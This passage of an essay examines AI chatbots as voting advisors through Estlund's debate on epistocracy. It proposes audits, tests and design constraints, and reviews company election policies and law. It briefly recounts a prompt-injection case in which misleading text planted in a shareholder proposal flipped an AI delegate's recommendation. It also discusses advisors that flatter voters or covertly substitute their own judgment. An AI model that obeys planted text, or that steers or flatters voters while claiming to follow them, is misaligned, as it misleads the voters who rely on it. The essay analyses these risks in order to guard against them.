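Researchers could also show people the recommendation and ask whether they endorse it. This matters especially for contested policies, where no set of facts settles the answer. But people are easily led, as the causal-inference specialists were by their AI agent, so some participants should get the opposite recommendation, with equally accurate facts. If Republicans endorse the two recommendations about equally often, their endorsement is weak evidence of what they really want. Asking again a month later, when participants have had a chance to talk to other people, would also help.

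Researchers could run a cheaper test without participants by giving the same biographies to models with opposite leanings, such as the two in the Convovo test, and having each act as a trustee. Both models would have the same facts about each voter's income, health and family. If one answered that Maria, the Republican manager, would be better off with universal healthcare and the other answered that she would not, at least one answer would be based on something other than the facts of her life.

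## Whether reasonable voters could reject the advisor

Even if those experiments showed that a trustee-style advisor did little more than correct factual mistakes, some thoughtful voters would still doubt that its experts know best. Such doubts carry great moral weight under Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, which holds that nobody has legitimate coercive power over another person "without a justification that could be accepted by all qualified points of view".

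A view can be qualified even if it is false. Estlund thinks the state may not coerce atheists on grounds drawn from Catholic doctrine, even if the Pope has "a pipeline to God's will", because atheism is a reasonable view whether or not it is correct. Unqualified views carry no weight, so a Nazi's rejection of a principle of racial equality is no objection to that principle.

The philosopher David Enoch complained that Estlund has no general account of which views qualify and settles each case ad hoc. Estlund admits this but replies that people can reason sensibly about which things are good without a general theory of goodness. That seems fair, but it leaves a lot of room for argument about cases he never considered, such as chatbots.

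### Naming the wise

Estlund's case against epistocracy takes four steps:

1. Power over other people needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.
2. Epistocrats justify giving some citizens more power by claiming that those citizens are wiser about politics.
3. Whichever citizens they name, somebody with a qualified point of view can deny the claim.
4. So the claim can't justify the extra power, even if it is true.

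Estlund calls this kind of claim an invidious comparison. It ranks some citizens above others in political wisdom to justify letting those ranked higher rule.

Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is the hardest case for Estlund, because Estlund grants that education improves political judgment. He responds with the demographic objection, which is that educated people may also share other traits that harm their judgment.

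Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), applies this objection to a literacy test corrected for demographic bias. Officials take everyone who can read, remove people until the group matches the population in race, class and gender, and give those who remain two votes each. This removes the known biases and keeps the benefit of literacy. Estlund still finds the scheme objectionable, on the ground that literacy may come with some bias nobody has thought of.

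Majority rule also puts some people under the power of others, since the losers of each vote must obey laws they opposed, but it doesn't rank voters. When votes are unequal, Estlund writes, some people are "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others". Unless that additional relation has its own justification, nobody should get extra votes.

Estlund doesn't object to unequal votes as such. A Rhode Islander has more say over Congress and the presidency than a New Yorker, but this arrangement doesn't depend on Rhode Islanders being wiser, and Estlund isn't sure he would change it. He also doesn't think equality is enough to justify democracy, since a coin toss treats everyone equally too. He therefore claims that democracy, under good conditions, makes better decisions than chance would, and that this claim could be acceptable to every qualified point of view. The claim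 is modest, but much of the criticism of his argument is about it.

### Hidden biases

In the 2006 debate, Caplan pointed out that his research comparing economists with the public had controlled for race, class, gender and religion. Estlund replied, in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), that people now know to check for those factors, but that "it's often hasty to suppose that history is over". He said a reasonable citizen could suspect that some other factor accompanies higher education and might do enough harm to outweigh its benefits. Under his requirement, that suspicion is enough, even though he didn't say that any such factor existed.

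Estlund's earlier essay gives a hypothetical example in which highly educated people are, for complicated reasons, more sexually frustrated than everyone else and therefore rule with an irrational puritanism. No researcher would check for this until somebody thought of it.

Ahlstrom-Vij had to answer the objection because modelled democracy also adjusts for known factors. His models use a knowledge quiz instead of education, but he accepts that a quiz could carry hidden biases too. He argues that if the critic names a factor, the modeller should build a better model. If the critic names none, the complaint is just that some unknown factor might be skewing the result, and only certainty could answer that. No electoral system offers certainty, because equipment fails, people stay at home, parties redraw districts to suit themselves, and officials suppress votes, sometimes unintentionally. So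 a critic who rejects modelled democracy because of an unnamed possible flaw would have to reject every electoral system, which Ahlstrom-Vij calls a Pyrrhic victory.

Mulligan turns this kind of reply into a general rule, the viability constraint, under which an objection from public acceptability is unsound if it rules out every plausible form of government. He then makes a parallel objection to democracy. Large electorates may be collectively wise, as the jury theorem suggests, but a reasonable person could believe that voters' biases outweigh this. Mulligan can at least cite evidence, including Caplan's work on economic errors and studies which found that Barack Obama lost a significant number of votes in 2008 because of racism. Estlund's unnamed factors lack evidence, and Mulligan thinks a reasonable objection needs some.

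In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) proposes a similar rule for objectors. Anyone who accepts that there must be some voting system can't reject unequal votes for a reason that is just as strong an objection to equal votes.

Estlund had already answered a version of this challenge from Yuval Eylon, another commentator on his book. He argued that we have no reason to suspect people of sharing a bias just because they voted the same way. Biased majorities do form, but women, black people and gay people have gained rights under majority rule with the help of people outside those groups. His theory also describes a democracy whose voters aim at the common good, which real voters may not do. He admits that he isn't sure whether reasonable people could still disagree, and that his argument for counting unnamed biases "runs out" at the literacy test.

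Estlund demands less than certainty. He requires that no reasonable person could share the doubt, and many doubts are unreasonable even though they could turn out to be right. It also matters that a broken voting machine doesn't rank citizens. Schemes that do, such as the literacy tests of the American South, have a terrible record, so it seems reasonable to suspect new ones more quickly. But Estlund also needs everyone to accept that majority rule does better than chance, and on that point his critics are right that an unnamed bias counts against both systems or neither.

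Ahlstrom-Vij offers to correct for any factor a critic can name, but naming a factor doesn't settle whether a model should correct for it. A critic could name authoritarian attitudes, for example, which he leaves out of his main referendum model for reasons a Leave voter could reasonably reject.

### Which unequal votes survive

Brennan concedes the most to Estlund. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he accepts for the sake of argument that a voter exam would breach the requirement, then compares the exam to a voting age. A voting age of 18 excludes some capable seventeen-year-olds while admitting David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan, and reasonable people can dispute where to draw the line. Brennan considers this a real injustice but not a horrible one. He thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, whereas universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing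 the verdicts of juries that everyone knows to be incompetent.

Brennan's comparison with voting ages is weaker than he suggests, because seventeen-year-olds only have to wait for the vote. He says that nearly anyone could pass the exam with enough effort, but an adult who kept failing would have to live with an official judgment that other adults are fitter to rule.

Lippert-Rasmussen denies that the requirement rules out unequal votes. Education could be correlated with helpful traits as well as harmful ones. If surveys showed that graduates were also much less prejudiced than everyone else, a citizen who knew about the surveys might have no reasonable objection to giving graduates extra votes.

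Lippert-Rasmussen also imagines a country in which almost everyone is a Nazi. The few who aren't are plainly better judges of politics, and only people with disqualified views deny it. The requirement by itself therefore wouldn't stop those few from ruling. He concludes that if Estlund accepts this, Estlund's quarrel with other epistocrats is a "family disagreement" about whose views to disqualify. This is logically correct, but it gives epistocrats little support in a country where most people's views are reasonable.

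He also has a milder scheme that is closer to real politics. Judges' votes could count for more on criminal justice and teachers' votes for more on schools, so everyone might belong to the favoured group on some question. An AI advisor that follows dentists on fluoride and economists on tariffs similarly matches experts to topics, but it leaves the votes equal.

### Advice and power

The requirement restricts coercive power, so it doesn't apply to an AI advisor that only recommends. It would apply if the law gave the advice some effect, for instance by giving a second vote to anyone who had consulted an approved advisor. A state that only built or promoted an advisor would be a harder case. In Cato Unbound's *How Bad Are Voters* (2006), Estlund encourages economists, doctors, nurses and many others to educate the public for its political role, and he thinks the state may help. But he would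 be careful about how specific the state's teaching was, and he says a view's truth "would not be enough to get it on the curriculum". By that standard, an election office that put a trustee-style advisor on its website would owe a justification to people who reasonably distrust the advisor's experts, while a private company would owe them no more than a newspaper does.

Private advice gives no expert a right to rule, but it could still indirectly weaken the usual case for enforcing the majority's decision. Estlund's defence of majority rule depends on its doing better than chance, which he attributes partly to people deliberating together before they vote. If most voters skip that deliberation and copy one model's answers, the election is only about as reliable as the model. A reasonable person might doubt that the model does better than chance on the minimum wage. This argument extends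 Estlund's theory, and it would apply just as well to an electorate that copied one television channel.

Lippert-Rasmussen gives a different reason for denying that superior knowledge always brings authority. People may work harder to carry out decisions they helped make, so a slightly worse policy that voters chose can turn out better than the best policy experts could impose. Advice keeps this benefit as long as voters feel the decision was theirs.

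### What a user's consent covers

The fact that people choose to consult an advisor doesn't settle whether other reasonable voters could reject it, because votes cast on its advice affect those voters too. Consent carries more weight when a patient agrees to an operation, since the operation is done only to the patient.

Suppose a town is voting on a ban on overnight street parking. A retired man asks a chatbot how to vote. It recommends voting yes, and he does. His neighbour has no driveway and will have to rent a garage if the ban passes. She never agreed to the chatbot and may not know that he used it.

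He didn't need her permission to ask the chatbot, just as he wouldn't have needed it to ask his brother. If she has a complaint, it is about how he used his power over her. On Brennan's account, each of n voters holds 1/n of the total political power, and everyone else may ask what justifies that share. His consent to the chatbot doesn't justify his share to her, because he can't consent on her behalf.

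Good advice might be an answer. If the chatbot explained what the ban would do to people without driveways, and he thought about it, he has treated her better than many voters would. If the chatbot considered only what would benefit him, as the trustee prompts in the MIT experiment required for each voter, she has more reason than he does to object to the advice.

Caplan saw voting similarly. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he argued that economists who stopped a majority from imposing a tariff would mostly be stopping it from bossing consumers around. Consumers who pay the tariff have much more reason to care whether the advice was good than whether the people who voted for the tariff had agreed to take it.

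Ahlstrom-Vij's answer to the charge of paternalism relies on the same fact, that votes bind other people, so it is hard to combine with an appeal to consent. The user's consent counts for a lot if his vote is mainly his own business, but then steering him away from his wishes for his own good is paternalistic. Treating the vote as everybody's business eases the worry about paternalism, but it also means that his consent justifies much less. His consent can still answer the complaint that the advisor imposed its judgment on him, provided he knew what kind of advice he was getting.

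### Fluoride and the minimum wage

Even for a ballot measure on adding fluoride to a town's water, which should be an easy case for an advisor that relies on experts, someone has to certify that the experts agree. In the MIT experiment, the researchers drew up the list of consensus-backed policies, and with a commercial chatbot much depends on the developer. It also isn't obvious whose agreement counts. Dentists treat tooth decay, while toxicologists study the doses. A voter might, not unreasonably, suspect that people who go into dentistry value dental health more than most people do, which is the kind of bias Estlund had in mind.

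Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, opposes epistocracy without relying on an acceptability requirement. He argues that the only plausible case for an expert's authority is that it makes up for other people's unreliability, so that case fails if obeying the expert presents them with much the same problem. Advice can fail in the same way. Advice about fluoride probably doesn't, because a voter who can't evaluate the research can still look up whether dental, medical and public health bodies broadly agree.

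Experts' agreement on the facts doesn't settle how to vote. Someone can accept that fluoride at the usual dose protects teeth and harms nobody, and still object to adding it to water that the whole town drinks, including people who never agreed to it. An advisor can properly correct a false belief about the health risk, but it would be wrong to present a yes vote as something the experts had established.

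The minimum wage is a harder case. Suppose a measure in an invented city would raise the pay of 1,000 workers from $12 to $14 an hour, and each works 2,000 hours a year. If 40 of them lose their jobs as a result, the other 960 gain $4,000 each, or $3.84 million in total, while the 40 lose $24,000 each, or $0.96 million. If 160 lose their jobs, the gains total $3.36 million and the losses $3.84 million. When economists disagree about which estimate is closer to the truth, a voter faces Viehoff's problem again, because deciding which economists to believe takes much of the knowledge she hoped to get from them.

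Now suppose all the economists agree that 40 workers would lose their jobs. The gains are then four times the losses, so a voter who counts every dollar equally, and ignores prices and profits, will vote yes. A voter who thinks a dollar lost along with a job matters five times as much as a dollar added to a wage will vote no. Economics can't show which of them is right. Estlund made a similar point in response to Caplan, arguing that political decisions are usually moral decisions too, so it isn't clear that an economic education equips people to make them. A trustee-style advisor that simply recommends a yes vote in effect applies its own weight to those lost jobs, and the voter can't tell whether she would have chosen the same one.

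## Design constraints and the objections they answer

An advisor could let the voter set that weight. It could show her how many jobs different economists expect the city to lose, ask how much a lost job matters to her, and work out which vote follows. Several constraints of this kind would make trustee-style advice less objectionable, though each has a drawback and some conflict with one another.

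In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Andrew Hall, who ran the Japanese chatbot experiment with Miyazaki, describes two opposite ways an advisor can go wrong. It can be an "Enlightened Absolutist" that treats a voter's preferences as raw material to refine, or it can be purely sycophantic. Most objections to trustee-style advice concern the Enlightened Absolutist, but a designer who worries only about that can easily end up with a sycophantic advisor.

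### Following or judging

A label is the easiest constraint to impose. Before giving advice, the advisor tells voters whether it is acting as a delegate, by reporting which option best fits the views they have stated, or as a trustee, by recommending what it thinks would serve them best. Voters can switch between the two. This answers the complaint that trustees can pass for delegates, because a Republican whose trustee often disagrees with him would know what kind of advice he was getting. But the label doesn't improve the trustee's judgment, and it doesn't help the people who have to live under the laws he helps to pass.

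A label can also be wrong without anyone intending it. A model that is supposed to follow may use its own views to fill gaps in what the voter has told it, as the agents on Habermolt seemed to do when they worked from profiles. Testers could check for this by giving one voter's statements to two models that lean opposite ways, such as the OpenAI and xAI models in the Convovo test. In following mode, both should name the same candidate. If they don't, either the voter has said too little to settle the choice or at least one of the models is judging. Testers could also ask users afterwards which kind of advice they received, and if half of them get it wrong, the label isn't working.

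### Correcting facts and leaving values alone

Another constraint lets the advisor correct a voter's factual beliefs but not her values. The voter says what she wants in her own words. The advisor works out which factual beliefs her choice depends on, gives her the evidence on any that look mistaken, and asks her to choose again. In Hall's version, the advisor should take values "as declared, not inferred" and say openly whether a disagreement concerns evidence or goals. Under this constraint, Margaret, the simulated Republican whose belief in self-reliance disappeared from her trustee's scores, would keep that belief.

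This constraint addresses the worry that a voter's "informed self" is really somebody else. But the advisor still decides which facts to raise. Without saying anything false, it could tell a voter who is considering a sales tax for a new hospital only about ambulance times, or only about what the tax would cost poor families.

Many voters also haven't worked out what their values imply for a long ballot. Hall built a prototype for his executive students at Stanford in which users write a "constitution" for the advisor on one side of the screen and talk to it on the other. They can see how the advice changes as they edit. A reader commented that asking people to write their own principles would make the tool useless to 95% of voters. The reader suggested that the advisor start with the one or two things a voter is sure of, then ask about other issues on which the remaining candidates differ.

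To test the constraint, researchers could invent two voters who share a false belief but have opposite values. Both should get the same correction, but on many ballot measures they should get different recommendations. If the recommendations keep converging, the advisor is doing more than correcting the false belief.

Facts about candidates matter as much as facts about policies. Hall proposes that election commissions or nonpartisan groups publish party positions in a standard machine-readable form that every AI system could query on equal terms. Voting advice websites already collect such data from parties' answers and from experts, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat drew over 21 million users in 2021. Such data would have made the chatbots in Japan less dependent on whichever party's website they could access, although it might not have been enough for the two models that had learned the association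 in training. Hall would also like newspapers and AI companies to negotiate access so that models can read reporting as well as campaign material.

But candidates may not act on the positions they state, so Hall wants advisors to compare candidates' claims with their voting records, and to tell voters when a candidate is too new to have a record to check.

### Experts whom the developer didn't choose

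A stricter rule would let the advisor steer voters only on claims where an outside body has documented expert agreement. The body would publish a list of these claims before the campaign, with each claim's scope, supporting evidence and the organisations that endorse it. The advisor could describe the disagreement on everything else but not take a side.

This moves the choice of experts from the developer to a body that the public can examine and challenge. It doesn't satisfy a reasonable voter who distrusts that body, and parties would fight over the body's membership once its list affected elections. A government would be a poor choice to write the list. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, opposed a federal proposal on AI accuracy, arguing that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". An official list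 of approved facts for voters would raise the same problem.

The main drawback is that the advisor would often have nothing to recommend. Only five of the fifteen policies in the MIT experiment could make the list, and even on those the advisor couldn't address the parts that depend on values. It also couldn't help with the contest for county judge.

This constraint is easy to test. Researchers can remove a claim from the list, change nothing else, and see whether the advisor stops steering on that subject. If it keeps steering, it was following its own default stance, a possibility the MIT experiment couldn't rule out.

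### Showing the gap, with reasons

The advisor can also ask the voter for her own choice first, then show it next to the recommendation and give the reasons for the difference. The voter can then reject those reasons one at a time. This design brings the advisor closer to the kind of influence Estlund defends.

But a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its recommendation. Suppose it recommends the hospital tax because the nearest emergency room is forty minutes away. Testers can change the forty minutes to ten and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same across many such changes, the stated reasons had no effect on it. Limiting the number of reasons would also help, since the AI persuaders that outdid human debaters seem to have done so largely by making so many claims.

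Mia Taylor's ballot shows why the reasons should include forecasts. Claude advised her to vote for Karen Bass to stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican, who for a time looked likely to reach the two-person runoff. Pratt then lost, and Bass and Nithya Raman advanced, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The advice may have been sensible at the time, but it depended on a guess about other voters, and Taylor needed to know how uncertain that guess was before she gave up the chance to vote for Raman.

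All this takes time, and people turn to chatbots to save time. An opinion article in The New Republic (2026) retells how Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat, faced 61 candidates for governor and finished his whole ballot with Claude in half an hour. If a ballot had thirty contests and each comparison took five minutes, the voter would need two and a half hours. Many people would go back to asking for a list of names, so a sensible advisor would give the full comparison only in contests where its recommendation differs from the voter's choice.

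### Several independent models

An advisor that consults several models and reports their disagreements reduces the power of any single developer. How well it guards against shared mistakes depends on how independent the models are. Statisticians have a simple formula for this when averaging estimates, such as forecasts of how many jobs a measure would cost. If n models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of

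n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

fully independent models. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 1.7. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.2, so the four extra models have added almost nothing. Researchers could estimate r by asking the models questions whose answers are known. The Japanese experiment, in which all five models favoured the Communists for left-leaning voters, suggests that it may be high for party recommendations.

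Hall would like companies to offer a range of ideologically diverse models instead of one that is supposedly neutral for everyone. That would give voters more choice, but models with different politics aren't necessarily independent. A liberal model and a conservative model that read the same mistaken report on the hospital's finances will both get the cost wrong. And if two models disagree because of their politics in nine contests out of ten, as the pair in the Convovo test did, a voter can learn very little about any one contest from their disagreement.

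Even a handful of independent systems would leave power fairly concentrated. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall imagines a market in which three AI systems control most of the votes cast on behalf of shareholders. Anyone who wanted to win a vote would study those three systems and write proposals to suit them rather than persuade the shareholders.

### Auditing who changes their vote

Auditors could test whether an advisor overrides some groups more than others by running the experiment that separates correction from replacement, in which a comparison group gets the facts without the recommendation. They should report results for consensus-backed and contested policies separately.

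Such audits need a lot of people. Suppose an advisor overrides 20% of Democrats' choices on a measure and 30% of Republicans'. Auditors need about 290 people from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 20% and 25%, they need about 1,100 from each. Audits of this size are affordable for a national referendum but not for every school board election. Auditors would also have to repeat them whenever the developer updated the model.

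Erikson argues that governments should require companies to adopt policies on voting advice and submit them to independent audits. In countries with no suitable agency, such as Canada, she suggests that universities or civil society groups could do the work if governments or companies gave them money and access to data. She admits that few voters would read the results, but newspapers would report them, as they did when the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots.

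An audit answers part of the demographic objection by showing whose views the advice overrides and whether facts explain why. Auditors can't settle what to do about the cases that facts don't explain, because that is a political question.

### Leaving the vote to the voter

The last constraint is that the advisor never casts the vote. This keeps the advisor an expert rather than a boss, in Estlund's terms, and lets citizens stop taking the advice whenever they like. The constraint doesn't limit the advisor's influence over those who keep following the advice.

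Hall's trial of a personal AI delegate gives a practical reason for the same rule. He wrote down his views on corporate governance with Claude's help, then asked the delegate about a contentious shareholder proposal concerning Microsoft's AI business. It recommended the vote he would have cast, and for his reasons. But when he planted misleading text in the proposal, the delegate switched its recommendation. He says it took him about ten minutes to work out how to do this.

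He also built an advisor to imitate ISS, a firm that tells large investors how to vote their shares. On 35 real proposals it agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time. It was harder to mislead than an advisor without those instructions, though he still managed to reverse one of its recommendations, and small changes in the wording of the instructions noticeably altered how often it matched the firm. Hall concludes that AI should be one advisor among many, and that users should get a warning when a slight rewording of a proposal would flip the recommendation. (Such a warning would have caught GPT-4o mini's contradictory votes on tariffs.)

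These were shareholder votes, but interested parties also write ballot measures. Hall expects campaigns to start drafting measures with AI readers in mind.

Giving voters the final say does little if they never overrule the AI. Researchers could test this in a mock election by giving some participants a recommendation that contradicts their stated priorities and counting how many notice. Many people probably would not, judging by the specialists who mostly chose whatever their AI agent favoured.

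### Where the constraints conflict

Personal tailoring makes audits harder. If an advisor draws on a year of earlier conversations, an auditor with a fresh account will see advice that no regular user gets. Auditors could ask for real users' histories, but those reveal people's political opinions and much else. If auditors invented histories instead, they would face the MIT experiment's problem of judging advice to people who don't exist. The simplest solution is to limit the advisor to what the voter tells it about the current ballot. Its advice would be less personal, but an auditor could reproduce it.

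If voters can choose between modes, someone who dislikes hearing that she is wrong can select following mode. If that mode repeats her mistakes back to her, its label only makes sycophancy sound respectable. It would be better to keep factual corrections on in both modes, so that the switch controls only whether the advisor makes its own recommendation. She could still leave for a chatbot that agreed with her, and a company that feared losing her would have a reason to soften the corrections.

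Correcting facts can also conflict with treating groups alike. If the measures on a ballot happen to involve more of one party's false beliefs, an honest advisor will correct that party's voters more often. An audit will record the difference, and a company under political pressure may reduce it by correcting those voters less. The comparison group is the best protection against this.

### One ballot, two measures

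Joan, an invented voter, manages the kitchen of a nursing home. Her city's ballot has a measure to add fluoride to the water and another to raise the minimum wage. She tells the advisor she plans to vote no on fluoride and yes on the wage increase, and she chooses judging mode.

When the advisor asks why she opposes fluoride, Joan gives two reasons. She has read that it damages the kidneys, and she dislikes adding anything to water that people can't avoid drinking. In this example, a panel of dental, medical and toxicology societies has documented that fluoride at the proposed dose reduces tooth decay and doesn't damage the kidneys. The advisor shows her the finding and asks whether her other reason would be enough by itself to oppose fluoride. Joan decides it wouldn't, because she cares more about children whose parents can't afford a dentist.

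The advisor gives the same facts and priorities to five models from different developers, and all five return yes. It then shows the voter her first choice (no), the recommendation (yes), and the claim about kidneys that accounts for the difference. If she had ranked the principle about shared water first, the recommendation would have been no, however good fluoride is for teeth.

On the minimum wage, the panel has found no agreement about how many jobs the city would lose, so the advisor may not take a side. It can still help Joan to see what her vote depends on. The figures are those of the earlier example, with 1,000 workers who each stand to gain $4,000 a year or lose $24,000. If j workers lose their jobs, the gains and losses balance when a dollar lost along with a job matters

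w = (1,000 − j) / 6j

times as much as a dollar added to a wage. A voter who gives lost jobs more weight than this should vote no.

| Jobs lost | Weight at which gains and losses balance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 4.0 |
| 80 | 1.9 |
| 160 | 0.9 |

Joan thinks a dollar lost with a job counts double. She should therefore vote yes if she expects fewer than about 77 lost jobs, and no if she expects more. The five models' estimates range from 30 to 150. The advisor shows her the range, explains that it can't tell her which estimate is right, and makes no recommendation. She stays with her original choice of yes.

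Auditors might later find that the advisor changed more Republican votes than Democratic ones on fluoride, but that the facts alone changed just as many in the comparison group. They might also find that the advisor hardly changed anyone's vote on the wage. These findings would give them no grounds for calling the advisor biased. Joan fills in the ballot herself and can still vote no on both measures.

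An advisor that obeys all of these constraints is nearly a delegate for a better-informed voter, and acts very little as a trustee. It never relied on its own view of what was good for Joan. It corrected one belief and worked out what followed from her values. The result is close to what Ahlstrom-Vij means by an informed preference, except that Joan confirmed it herself, so no model was needed to estimate it. Her neighbours still have no say in how the advisor influenced her, and a neighbour who objects to fluoride on principle will still have to drink the water.

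### What AI companies promise

The companies' published rules require much less. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which it updated on 20 October, OpenAI promises to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". It says the model is designed not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them. OpenAI bans political advertising on its platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages, and it takes voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. None of these rules forbids ChatGPT from recommending a candidate to someone who asks.

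In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic similarly promises answers that help people reach their own conclusions without steering them. The document has no explicit rule about recommending a vote, so it is hard to tell whether Claude's advice to Taylor followed the policy.

Anthropic also reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and has published its method and data so that others can repeat the test. But the test doesn't ask the model to advise anyone, so a high score doesn't guarantee even-handed voting advice.

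Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, compared the companies in June. Google's election page didn't discuss political bias. xAI had no clear election policy, and its chatbot would readily endorse candidates. Bernard also noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic both count a refusal to discuss a political topic against a model when they measure bias, and he doubts that refusing indicates bias. This scoring gives developers a reason to make their models answer, which may help voters who want information but is riskier when they ask whom to vote for.

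### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers some voting advisors directly. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote, unless voters never see its output. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, as The National Law Review reported that month.

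The Act judges a system's intended purpose by what its provider says in the instructions, marketing and technical documents, so a general chatbot probably isn't high-risk merely because people ask it how to vote. Hall observes that no AI company wants to advertise its product as a political advisor, which suggests that few will describe their products in a way that makes them high-risk. A newspaper that built a voting advisor on top of a chatbot might fall into the high-risk category, though it could argue that it meant to inform voters, not influence them. That defence would be easier to make for a delegate-style advisor than for a trustee, which is meant to recommend something other than what the voter would have chosen.

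Erikson notes that another EU law, the political advertising regulation, requires platforms to disclose how they target political ads, and that major platforms responded by refusing such ads altogether. She offers the independent audits under the EU's Digital Services Act as a model for auditing chatbots' advice.

In the United States, the closest thing to a rule is a proposal about honesty in marketing. The FTC (2026), the country's consumer protection agency, voted 2–0 in July to seek comments on a statement that AI companies may be deceiving customers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The statement would apply an existing law against deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable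 consumer and affect their decisions about a product.

The proposal is narrower than its language suggests. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) points out that it applies to companies' claims about their models, not to the opinions the models express. A company could build a chatbot with a political agenda as long as it clearly disclosed this. If it stayed silent, the FTC would argue that selling an AI system implies that its answers are free of ideology. Moriarty thinks this argument is weak, because the agency itself held in an earlier case that treating mere omissions as deception would stretch the idea almost without limit.

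Under the FTC's proposal, deliberate steering could be deceptive whether the developer was responding to public pressure or promoting its own policy preferences, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that obeying a state's anti-discrimination law would be no excuse. A company that adjusted its advisor after an audit to make it override both parties equally often might therefore have to tell users about the change. However, an unintended lean that a model picked up from its training data would probably fall outside the proposal, and much of the lean in current models may be of that kind.

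Critics also ask who would decide what counts as ideological. The article in The New Republic answers that it would be the Trump administration, which has spent a year attacking AI companies as "woke". The article adds that the proposal mentions xAI only as an example of a company that advertises accuracy, even though xAI has repeatedly adjusted Grok to suit Musk's views. (A July 2025 executive order, which Fortune describes, already bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to ideology, but it applies to government purchases and not to advice for voters.)

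The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has had no binding effect. Comments closed on 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that a policy statement is the FTC's least binding tool, so even a final version would carry limited weight.

Very few of the design constraints are legal requirements. The requirement that the voter make the final choice comes from election law, not AI law. In the United States, a company that advertised a following mode and secretly used it to push its own candidates would probably be breaking existing law on deception, and the FTC's proposal would extend the same reasoning to companies that say nothing. From December 2027, the few advisors covered by the EU's duty to examine data for bias will have to do part of what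 a group audit would do. Neither EU law nor US federal law requires an advisor to hold a voter's values fixed, rely on documented expert agreement, show the gap between her choice and its own, or consult more than one model.

Brazil's electoral court adopted a much simpler rule in March 2026, when it banned chatbots from giving any voting advice. If companies obey, this prevents chatbots from acting as trustees while passing for delegates. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far because it also takes away help from people who find party programmes and voter guides hard to use.
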